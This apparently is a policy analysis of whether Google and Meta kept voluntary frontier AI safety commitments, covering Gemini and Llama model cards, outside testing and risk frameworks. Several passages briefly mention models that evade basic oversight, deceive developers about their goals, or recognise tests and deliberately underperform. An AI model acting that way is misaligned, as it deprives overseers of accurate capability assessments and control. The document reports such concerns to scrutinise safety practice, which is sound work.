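#### Assessing risk before deployment

Google did at least some of the risk assessment that the Seoul commitments call for before deployment. Its spokesperson told Fortune that, before release, the model had undergone both development tests and "assurance evaluations" by staff outside the development team. Google wrote in the first model card that its evaluations, including those under its Frontier Safety Framework, "were held prior to release". Nobody has produced evidence to the contrary, so there is no proven breach of this promise.

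There is some reason to doubt that Google had finished the dangerous-capability tests by 25 March. The spokesperson did not mention them on 2 April. In the 9 May card, Google dropped the words "prior to release" and said that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a threshold. Google may have relied on the older model's results to launch and finished testing the new model afterwards, which is close to what Bankston suspected. But the wording could have changed only because the card by then covered a second version with a different release date.

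Google's framework is designed to rely on an older model's results, and the prediction based on them turned out to be correct. But this approach depends on each model being only modestly better than the last. The Gemini Team later wrote that it ran its full set of tests because Gemini 2.5 Pro was markedly better than Gemini 2.0 Pro across the board.

#### Giving outsiders access

The companies also agreed in Seoul to consider, "as appropriate", the results of evaluations by outside parties such as independent evaluators and their home governments. Google told TIME that it gave the model to UK AISI only after the release on 25 March. This did not break the wording of the promise, because Google's home government is that of the United States.

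It is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the promise, though. Google had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models to evaluate, and signed the commitments at a summit that the UK co-hosted. Anything UK AISI found after 25 March could improve later versions of the model or its safeguards, but could not affect the decision to release.

The other outside tests also seem to have come late. TIME did not report when each of the named groups, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, got access. But the Gemini Team wrote that its outside testing focused on the version labelled 05-06, which Google released on 6 May, six weeks after the first launch. Unless there were earlier tests that Google has not described, no outsider's findings informed the decision to release the model in March.

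#### Publishing the results

As Transformer argued, Gemini 2.5 Pro was powerful enough to need a report under the White House commitments, judging by the benchmark scores Google reported. The Seoul promise of "public transparency" also applied. In October 2023, Google had also signed up to a voluntary G7 code of conduct that calls for public reporting of a system's capabilities and limitations.

The White House and Seoul texts set no deadline, so publishing a report a month after the model's release does not violate the wording of either. The first model card alone would not have satisfied the White House text, which calls for the results of adversarial testing, but Google's later documents largely supplied what was missing.

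The late report still seems to have violated the spirit of the commitments. One purpose of these reports is to show whether a model was fit to deploy, so most readers would expect one by the time the model is released. PauseAI, which made the most detailed case against the company in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, also considered the late report a violation of the spirit of the commitments.

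#### Disclosing whether governments took part

PauseAI reserved the phrase "explicitly violated" for the last of the Seoul commitments, in which the companies agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" are involved in assessing risks. This is the strongest charge, because "if at all" means a company has to answer even when no government took part. In April, Nolan and Kahn reported that Google had not replied to their direct questions about government involvement. In the longer card Google referred only to "third party external testers", and in June it described them as civil society and commercial organisations. It confirmed UK AISI's involvement in August, when TIME was reporting on the letter.

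On an ordinary reading, Google broke this promise and then partly repaired the breach. The commitment is about explaining things to the public, and Google stayed silent for nearly five months after journalists asked, though a yes or no would hardly have revealed a commercial secret. Google could answer that this commitment also has no deadline, and that it covers the company's general process, not a list of testers for each model. That reading is possible. Google's reported replies still do not settle whether the American government tested the model.

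Google says there was no breach. Its spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", and that its models undergo checks by UK AISI and other outside testers as part of its development process, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". That statement is accurate, but someone who read only that would probably assume that UK AISI had tested the model before its release.

### Was the March release only an experiment?

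On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, gave TechCrunch another defence, which TIME summarised. She said the model had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release. She said Google had already run safety tests, was releasing the model in a limited way to collect feedback and improve it, and would publish a model card when it launched the production version.

This argument has some merit. Releasing a model in stages is a sensible way to find problems, and a company that had to write a long report on every short-lived version might release fewer of them for testing. Google replaced the March version after six weeks. If it had given the model to only a few hundred vetted testers, few people would have objected to the missing model card.

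But this release was not limited in any ordinary sense, because anyone with a free account could use the model by the time Doshi spoke. Google had also written on 28 March, in *Listen to our podcast episode all about Gemini 2.5* (2025), that it had "released" the model that week, and quoted Doshi calling it one of the best in the industry. The White House commitment covers public releases and makes no exception for experimental ones. The signatories of the open letter similarly wrote that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

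Google changed the model's label between the launch and the first card without changing the model. It titled that card "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", but the benchmark scores in it came from the experimental version of 25 March. Google confirmed in a footnote to the May card that the two names referred to the same model.

Google did not stick to Doshi's rule either. She had tied the card to the production launch, which came on 17 June, but Google published a first card two months before that and a much longer one in April. Google deserves credit for this openness, but publishing early undermines the argument that a safety report has to wait until the experiment is over.

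If governments accepted the argument, a company could delay its safety report for as long as it called a model "experimental", even if millions of people were using it. Google also told Kahn and Nolan that it would publish a full report "once per model family". Bankston worried that Google might then publish no separate results for versions adapted for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original.

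### How much the breach mattered

People who work on AI safety disagreed about how serious this was. In online discussion of the letter, one sceptic argued that Google had not necessarily broken its commitments, because it had promised to report publicly but not to do so on launch day. Others replied that the sceptic had overlooked the commitment on government involvement, and that the letter had if anything understated the problem, since it was written before Google confirmed that UK AISI had been given access late. The sceptic then accepted that Google had not fully complied, but didn't much care about these particular commitments.

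That indifference can be defended, since the tests found no capability above Google's thresholds and publishing the results sooner would not have made the model safer to use. Google was not unusual, either. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool that February, and when the letter came out xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it had released in July.

Transformer gave the best argument on the other side, which is that when companies regulate themselves, outsiders can enforce good practice only if they can see what the companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was by many accounts better than those models. For more than a month, nobody outside Google could tell from the company's publications whether Gemini had the same problem. The reassuring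 results of 28 April do not weaken this argument, because Google released the model without knowing how the public would judge them.

Giving UK AISI late access was probably a more serious failing than publishing the model card late. Readers have to take most of a model card on trust, even when it is published on time. With earlier access, government testers might have found something Google had missed, in time for Google to act on it before the launch.

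### Whether the promise or the letter changed anything

There is no evidence that the duty to publish changed the launch date. Google released the model on 25 March without a report, and does not appear to have missed an earlier announced date. The only release date it is known to have changed is that of an updated version, which it brought forward. On 6 May Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) that the company was releasing this version "a couple of weeks early" because developers had done impressive things with the model. Google published the revised model card three days later.

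The March launch therefore belongs under "no visible effect", and the later cards and report moved it to "documented only". Criticism may have sped up the documentation. Doshi had linked the card to the production launch, and it appeared less than two weeks after she spoke. But Google had already told Fortune that documentation was coming, so it may have planned an April card all along.

Google does not appear to have sent the parliamentarians a formal answer. Its spokespeople gave statements to TIME and Fortune the day the letter came out. These partly met the third demand, but only for one model. Google does not seem to have published the definition of deployment or the timeline that the signatories asked for. PauseAI later reported that another MP had signed, and the page with the letter still ends with a request for a response.

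Google DeepMind later issued a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro's dangerous capabilities, but nothing links that decision to the letter. Google was already publishing model cards for its newer models when the parliamentarians wrote. The card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is dated 1 August, four weeks earlier.

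## Google's launches after Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google has nearly always published a model card by launch day for its main launches since August 2025, which addresses the most prominent complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is less clear whether the company's safety framework has ever held back a model. In the two possible cases, both from 2026, Google missed its own release date for one flagship model by months and initially gave the next one only to vetted security experts.

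### What the framework requires

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, is built on five critical capability levels. Each describes the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route if it had no safeguards. Three concern misuse: helping people with modest resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, helping with high-impact cyberattacks, and systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The other two concern AI research. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

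Google also sets two kinds of lower threshold. Alert thresholds give early warning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the one for cyberattacks. Tracked capability levels are for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers models that can understand their own situation and evade basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control.

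| Test result | What the framework requires of Google |
|---|---|
| Below every mark | Nothing further |
| Alert threshold reached | Work out how close the model is to the critical level, and draw up a response plan |
| Tracked level reached | Add safeguards, test them, and have an internal body accept the residual risk before release |
| Critical level reached | The same, plus a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that safeguards have made the severe risks acceptable |

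The last two rows do require Google to hold a model back. It may release such a model "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". But Google doesn't name the people in this governance function, set a numerical threshold for "acceptable", or say what happens to a model that fails the review. It also concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Outsiders have no vote in the decision, and Google writes only that it "may engage" governments and others where appropriate, so a launch without any outside testing would not breach the framework.

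The rules on timing are firmer. Google has to test a new frontier model against the levels before first releasing it outside the company. It can skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. It can also skip it for later versions that are not materially more capable. The public "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro could hardly have qualified as low-risk under this wording. The glossary defines external deployment as any release to people or organisations outside Google, which partly provides the definition that UK lawmakers had requested the previous August. However, the framework sets no date for publishing the test results.

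### The exception for other companies' models

When Google judges residual risk, it can consider what other companies have already released. Google reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. Google can also accept a lower level of security for model weights than it recommends if that level matches what others use for comparable models, or if it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

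Much as with Bard's release after ChatGPT, the argument for this is that withholding a model protects almost nobody if people can already misuse a competitor's. Google adds that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

This exception lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone else. If each developer measures its own risk against the others' products, all of them can reach a dangerous level with weak safeguards, and each can truthfully report that its own launch made little difference. The exception is also most useful to a company that is behind, because somebody else will often have released something comparable first. In September 2026 Google's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely watched performance ranking, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).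 Nothing public shows that Google has used the exception to justify a particular launch.

### How the duty changed between versions

Google has published four versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The first, from May 2024, set critical levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. In the second, from February 2025, Google recommended how tightly to guard model weights at each level. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* also notes procedures for deploying models that people could misuse, and an approach to models that deceive developers about their goals.

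Google published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the definitions of the critical levels and now described how it explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable. In version 3.1, on 17 April 2026, Google added the tracked levels and raised the recommended security for the three misuse levels to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

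Most of these changes tightened the rules. A model that could help with a significant but not catastrophic weapons attack now needs a review before release, even if it is below the critical level. A Substack analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall, but called the new governance section thin and found that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. It also pointed out that this was the only version Google had published without a press release. Google instead added a note to its blog post from the previous September.

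Version 3.1 made the duty harder to check by removing a number that outsiders could have argued about. The cyber threshold that Google applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro specified a tenfold cut in the cost of major attacks. Under version 3.1, a model reaches the cyber level if it gives "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The new definition may well cover more models, since a model could do severe harm without cutting costs tenfold.

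Version 3.1 also falls short of the Seoul promise "not to develop or deploy" a model whose risks nobody can reduce. For the misuse levels, Google needs adequate safeguards only before an external release. It can keep developing the model and using it internally as long as it judges the weights secure enough. Google also does not promise to pause when a model triggers an alert.

### When the model cards appeared

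Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the date Google published or last updated each of its model cards. A card that Google last updated on launch day can't have been late.

| Model | Launch | Date on Google's list of cards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 |
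| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (restricted), 13 October 2026 (public) | 13 October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 (public) | None listed on 23 November 2026 |

This is a clear improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The documents also grew. Google wrote in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it was including more essential information than in earlier cards, and it published a separate report on the model's dangerous capabilities the same month. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long.

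Embarrassment over Gemini 2.5 Pro could have contributed to the improvement, and so could the laws in Europe and California that now rely on safety frameworks. Google's framework doesn't require a public report at launch.

Carbon is the exception. Google announced it on 28 October, and Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called it the company's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Thirteen days later, the list still had no card for it. The Argon card didn't cover Carbon either, because Google had last updated it two weeks before announcing Carbon. Google may have published Carbon's safety results somewhere else. If it didn't, it repeated the lapse that led to the complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro, this time with its strongest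 model.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro: an alert and a release

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's most advanced for complex tasks. The card also disclosed that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, according to a summary of the same title by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company policies. Google still released the model, reporting that it had not reached the critical level and that its safeguards remained active.

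Version 3.0 of the framework was in force at the time, but alerts seem to have worked in much the same way in the versions before and after it. Under version 2.0, Google kept Gemini 2.5 Pro on the market after its cyber alert. Under version 3.1, an alert leads to an assessment and a response plan. If Google finds the risks acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, that plan may consist of moving the alert threshold.

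So the framework allowed the release because an alert is a warning about future models. That is defensible, since a company that stopped every launch at the alert would in effect have lowered the critical level and lost the time it is supposed to spend preparing.

It also means the decision didn't depend on how good the safeguards were. Under version 3.1 of its process, Google needs a safety case and a formal decision on residual risk only when a model reaches a level. For a model that has only set off an alert, the main evidence is capability tests, which have to show that the model can't yet do the dangerous thing. Google doesn't have to prove that its filters and refusals would stop an attacker if the model were capable of it.

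A lot therefore depends on the tests and on where Google draws the line. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold in spring 2025. Nearly a year later, a considerably newer model had also passed it, but Google still placed that model below the critical level, even though it describes alert thresholds as only marginally earlier than critical levels. Google may have set the alert threshold cautiously early, or the critical level may be vague enough that a model can keep approaching it without ever reaching it. Because the definition contains no number, it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

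### The flagship that missed its date

Google's clearest delay was of Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it did not launch in June 2026 as promised. In May, shortly before the company's I/O conference, Sundar Pichai said Google was already using the model internally and that it would "roll out to everyone next month". eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* quotes the promise.

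Google was taking extra time to improve Gemini 3.5 Pro, especially at coding, according to a mid-July Bloomberg investigation carried by several outlets. It had changed the training data in late June to improve the model, but "the results were disappointing", according to 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*. Current and former employees also blamed Google's many layers of stakeholders and overlapping coding projects in different divisions, according to Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro*. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 3% after the news, Outlook Business' *Google delays Gemini 3.5 Pro release over coding issues* reported.

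The only hint of a safety reason for the delay came from Google. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was testing 3.5 Pro and other models with partners, and that it was "productively engaged with the U.S. government on model testing and broader frameworks". Business Report paraphrased this as work with the government before the model's release, which makes it sound like a condition for launching. But in the statement eWeek quotes, Google doesn't say that the government was testing 3.5 Pro or that the company was waiting for an answer. Government testing could have accounted for some of the delay, but the coding problems are enough to explain it.

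On 21 July Google released three other models and said that 3.5 Pro was still in testing. One of the three, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, finds and repairs software flaws, and Google offered it at first only to governments and selected partners, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026). Google thus restricted a model with obvious potential for misuse, but it built the model as a specialist security tool, and there is no sign that it ever planned a wider launch.

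In early September, Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon". Fortune cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had discarded internal candidates for the model because they didn't improve enough on Flash, its cheaper line. News of dropped models rarely becomes public, and in this case the reported reason was performance. Google DeepMind's list of model cards had no entry for 3.5 Pro in late November, so the company appears to have skipped it and gone straight to Gemini 4.

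### Gemini 4 Argon's two weeks with vetted users

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an AFP story in Digital Journal, reported that Google withheld the model from the public "for now" and gave it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to avoid misuse by hackers. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the experts got the model through Google's Fairwind Program, without its usual guardrails. Google said that Argon had already found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. A head start lets defenders find and repair such flaws before attackers have the same tool.

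Thirteen days later, Google opened Argon to everyone. Two hours after the launch announcement, Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety and security in a post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

The safety report on Argon covers independent testing for each of the three kinds of misuse, and Google's own attempts to bypass the safeguards against cyberattacks and chemical and biological harm. The weapons chapter also examines whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them, which matters when a release can rest on a finding that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some of the work. The report is dated October, so the independent tests it describes probably came before the public launch, but not necessarily before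 the vetted experts got the model.

Of Google's launches since Gemini 2.5 Pro, Argon's is the most likely to have been changed by the framework. A written rule applied, Google gave a safety reason at the time, and for two weeks the model reached far fewer people than it would have in a normal release. Google also had a strong competitive reason to release Argon at once. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, described a long gap at the top of Google's range and thought the model could be a huge catch-up for the company. Earlier Gemini models had already set off the cyber alert, so Google had been warned to prepare for a more dangerous one.

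Google's apparent plans weaken the case, since it had not missed an announced date for public release. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", which sounds more like a two-stage launch than one interrupted by a test result. Google announced Carbon on 28 October and opened it to the public on 10 November. That 13-day gap was the same as Argon's, which suggests that Google was following a schedule.

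Other causes are also hard to rule out. IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026) reported that wider access was waiting on further performance testing as well as safety testing. The announcement was also good publicity for Google, which had spent the summer explaining why its flagship was late. Google doesn't appear to have tied the wait to a critical capability level or any other part of the framework.

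Argon therefore counts as changed in form, probably for safety reasons and possibly because of the framework. No Google launch is publicly known to have missed a planned date or been blocked because of the framework.

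## Meta's Llama releases and its first risk thresholds

Google runs its flagship Gemini models on its own computers, so it can tighten a model's safeguards or withdraw the model after launch. Meta gave up that control when it released its Llama language models with open weights. The decision to release therefore matters more for Llama than for Gemini. Meta published its first thresholds for making that decision in February 2025.

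### The Frontier AI Framework

Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the summit in France, the deadline for the Seoul signatories. It labelled the text version 1.1 but also called it the first iteration.

Meta starts from catastrophes it wants to prevent. For each one it writes threat scenarios, which describe how an attacker might use a model to get through an essential part of the plan, and lists abilities the model would need. The framework covers six outcomes:

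| Area | Catastrophic outcome | Example of an ability the model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | An automated break-in, from start to finish, to a company network protected by best practice | Solving complex hacking challenges at a professional's level |
| Cyber | Automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them | Finding and exploiting flaws in real, complex code |
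| Cyber | Widespread economic damage from long-running scams carried out at scale | Completing tasks with many steps on websites and other tools |
| Chemical and biological | Spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill | Summarising technical information for non-experts |
| Chemical and biological | Spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled people | Expertise at PhD level |
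| Chemical and biological | Development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities by highly skilled people | The same expertise, plus use of biological design tools |

An outcome belongs on the list only if it is plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Net new" means that nobody can currently bring it about at the same scale, cost or skill level using existing tools.

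Meta then assigns the model to one of three levels, based largely on uplift, the ability a model gives people beyond what they would have without it.

| Level | What the model does | What Meta has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | It may release the model |
| High | Gives significant uplift, but doesn't enable anyone to carry out a whole scenario | Keep the model within a core research team until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
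| Critical | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and safeguards can't reduce the risk in the proposed deployment | Stop development and limit access to a small number of experts |

According to the glossary, a model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Meta set no number for significant uplift, saying the science of testing is not yet robust enough. Senior managers approve the final assessment.

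Meta can lower the risk rating of even a critical model. It pauses development and looks for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds a new threat scenario to the framework and tests the model again, and the rating can drop to high. This is partly reasonable, since an attacker who gets past one obstacle may still fail at the next, but it also lets Meta rewrite the test after a model has failed it.

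### Why critics thought the bar was too high

Suppose Meta tests how much a new model, Osprey, would help criminals automate a long-running scam, one of the listed threat scenarios. In this invented test, teams with only the internet complete 10% of the tasks. Teams that can also use AI models already on the market complete 38%, and teams with Osprey complete 40%.

Meta's glossary defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". Osprey adds only 2 percentage points on that comparison, so it is moderate risk and Meta can release the weights, even though the model gives the criminals real help. Compared with the internet alone, Osprey adds 30 points and would probably be high risk, so Meta would have to hold it back until safeguards reduced the risk. Osprey isn't critical risk on either comparison, because criminals could run the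 scam without it.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, welcomed Meta's acknowledgement that some models may be too dangerous to release. But it asked whether a model still "uniquely" enables an attack if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. It also objected that a model crosses a threshold only if it has every ability a scenario requires. That slightly overstates the requirement, since significant help with key tasks is enough for a model to be rated high risk. But Meta's first round of tests does look for the full set of abilities, and a model that lacks one may never reach an uplift study.

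Over time, the comparison with existing models also becomes easier to pass, because every strong model that a company releases, including Meta's own, becomes an existing resource. Ten releases that each add 3 points could all count as moderate, although together they add 30. Google's exception for risks that rival models already pose has a similar weakness.

The rule on stopping development is even narrower, because it applies only if safeguards can't reduce the risk "in the proposed deployment context". Meta could therefore continue development by proposing a heavily filtered closed release. That would still be a real change to the launch, but Meta would hardly ever have to stop development.

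Another reading of the framework makes the critical level easier to reach. In the scam scenario, the model has to automate the scam for significantly less than criminals pay on the black market. If Osprey were the first tool to do that, the scenario as written would be impossible without it, so Osprey would be critical even though scams already exist. Meta doesn't say which reading is right, and its own managers make the decision.

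A test like Meta's can be defended on the grounds that the abilities that help an attacker are mostly useful for other things. A threshold based only on graduate-level biology would hold back a model that mainly helps students. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Meta, notes that thresholds based only on capability can miss how people would use a system after its release. Meta similarly wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk". Another argument, which also applies to Google's exception, is that releasing a model does little extra harm if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Meta has since moved towards its critics on the wording, replacing "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" in its 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

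### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, its largest openly available model at the time, in July 2024. Meta had signed the Seoul commitments two months earlier but had not yet set any risk thresholds. It had, however, promised the White House that it would red-team major releases and publish the results.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's research paper on the model family, describes a study in which 62 Meta volunteers, half of them experienced hackers and half novices, attempted two simulated cyberattacks of similar difficulty. They had only the internet for the first attack and could also use Llama 3.1 405B for the second. Neither group did significantly better with the model.

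Everyone used the model on their second attempt, so practice could have made it look more helpful than it was. That makes the lack of improvement more convincing. But with only 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Meta also tested whether the models could carry out a ransomware attack on their own. They mapped the target's network well but never broke in, in 20 runs with the 70B model and 23 with the 405B model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a fuller account of the cyber tests, still recommends that cloud companies hosting Llama 3 use Llama Guard 3, a filter Meta released with it. Meta could only recommend this, because people who run the weights themselves can leave the filter out.

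In the test for chemical and biological weapons, pairs of people with little or moderate relevant skill spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious attack. Some pairs had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, software for running code and a library of hundreds of scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans on each stage of an attack, from acquiring the agent to delivering it, and the pairs with Llama did not do significantly better. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

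In its account of the study, Meta says it had enough participants for the statistical analysis but does not give the number of teams or their scores. The study also assessed written plans, which may not show whether a model would help someone do the laboratory work.

Later studies found different results for laboratory work and computer-based tasks. In the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Access to the models made no significant difference to how many people completed a core set of tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports evidence of uplift among novices who used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for biology tasks done at a computer. Meta's 2024 result is therefore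 plausible for a model of that time, but it can't replace tests of newer ones.

Llama 3.1 would very probably have counted as moderate under the later framework. At least for cyberattacks, it passed a stricter test than the framework's, because Meta compared using the model with using only the internet. The release belongs under "documented only" because Meta published evidence that it had looked for dangerous capabilities, but nothing suggests that the tests affected the launch.

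### Llama 4

On 5 April 2025, two months after publishing the framework, Meta released the weights of two new models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Anyone who accepted the licence could download them, although Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* excluded people and companies based in the European Union.

The framework should have applied to Llama 4, though this is arguable because Meta defines its scope inconsistently. Meta says in the introduction that the framework covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but in the glossary it defines frontier AI as models that exceed them, which would exclude a model that only matches them. Meta doesn't appear to have used this inconsistency to avoid applying the framework. It described Llama 4's performance on text and images as industry-leading, and it tested the models for the kinds of harm the framework covers.

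Meta disclosed little about those tests. In its model card, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), Meta says it identified the abilities an attacker would need and built challenges to test for them in Llama 4 and comparable models. It concludes that Llama 4 does not "introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". For chemical and biological weapons, Meta says it ran "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" and did more red-teaming, but it doesn't report the results. It gives no figures for either kind of risk and doesn't state whether Llama 4's risk was moderate, high or critical.

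Readers can infer Llama 4's risk level only from its release. If Meta followed its framework, it must have judged the risk to be moderate, because the framework would otherwise have barred it from releasing the weights. But the release would look the same to readers if Meta had never applied the framework, so it is no evidence that Meta did.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted about one page on frontier risks in Llama 4's model card, compared with 8 pages in the equivalent documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and 36 for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Page counts are a crude measure, but the institute also noted that Meta gave no quantitative results. In November, the institute found that Meta still had not disclosed the methods or scope of its chemical and biological tests.

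The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford's CRFM, a centre that studies large AI models, gave Meta a point for publishing its thresholds. It gave Meta no points for disclosing the results of its risk tests or for saying whether anyone outside the company had evaluated the model before release.

Meta thus published much less about Llama 4's risks after adopting a framework than it had about Llama 3.1's before. This didn't violate the framework, in which Meta said only that it planned to keep sharing "relevant information" through model cards and research papers. It is harder to reconcile with the White House commitment to publish the results of adversarial tests, since Llama 4's model card gives no such results for chemical and biological weapons.

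Meta's general defence of its approach is that openness is a form of transparency. *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), published with the framework, argued that outsiders can assess an open model for themselves, which helps Meta anticipate and reduce risks. It also said that open-source AI was "essential" to American leadership in technology and national security. In the Llama 4 card, Meta added that no testing could cover every scenario and that developers should run their own tests before using the models.

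Outside scrutiny after an open release is a poor substitute for published tests before it. Researchers can examine a downloaded model far more thoroughly than one they can reach only through a company's website, but they have to wait until Meta has released it. If they then find that Llama 4 gives dangerous help with a weapon, Meta can warn people and improve the next model, but it can't recall this one.

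The Llama 4 release barely qualifies as "documented only". The model card's cyber paragraph uses the framework's language of catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios, and gives a conclusion. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta showed that it ran tests but not that it applied a threshold.

### The postponement of Behemoth

Meta delayed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. The company first planned to release it at its developer conference in April, then moved the date to June, and then to "fall or later", according to Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*, which summarised a May 2025 Wall Street Journal report.

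One could easily cite this as evidence that the framework worked. Meta was holding back its most powerful model three months after promising to hold back dangerous ones. The answers to two of the four questions also support this interpretation, since a written rule already existed and the release had slipped from its planned date.

The other two questions rule out the Behemoth delay as evidence. Meta didn't cite the framework or any safety concern. *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) notes that Meta didn't comment on the report and had never publicly committed to a release date. The Journal's sources instead attributed the delay to engineers struggling to improve the model enough. SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025) added that Meta was worried Behemoth would not live up to the company's earlier claims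 about its performance. Senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4.

A safety test could have added to the delay without anyone outside Meta knowing. But a model that disappoints its developers is less likely to give attackers help they can't get elsewhere, which is what Meta's thresholds measure. Meta would also have looked better if it had blamed the delay on safety. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its date a year later, reportedly for much the same reason, and neither delay is evidence of whether a safety framework can hold a model back.

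### Zuckerberg's caution about open source

On 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) would raise new safety concerns. He said Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". A year earlier, he had called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

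The new position had some precedent. Nolan also noted that Zuckerberg had said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in AI's capabilities might make it unsafe to open-source a model. Meta had withheld Voicebox in 2023 because of the risk of misuse, well before it had a framework. So the concern about safety may well have been sincere. But Zuckerberg did not mention the framework, its thresholds or any particular model in the letter.

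Zuckerberg gave other reasons the same day on an investor call, whose transcript Meta (2025) published. An analyst asked whether his views on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and sought greater returns on its spending. He replied that they had not "particularly changed", since Meta had always released some models and kept others, and he expected it to keep releasing leading open models. Before turning to safety, he added that some models were becoming too big for many other people to use, and that Meta had to consider whether sharing them would mainly help its competitors.

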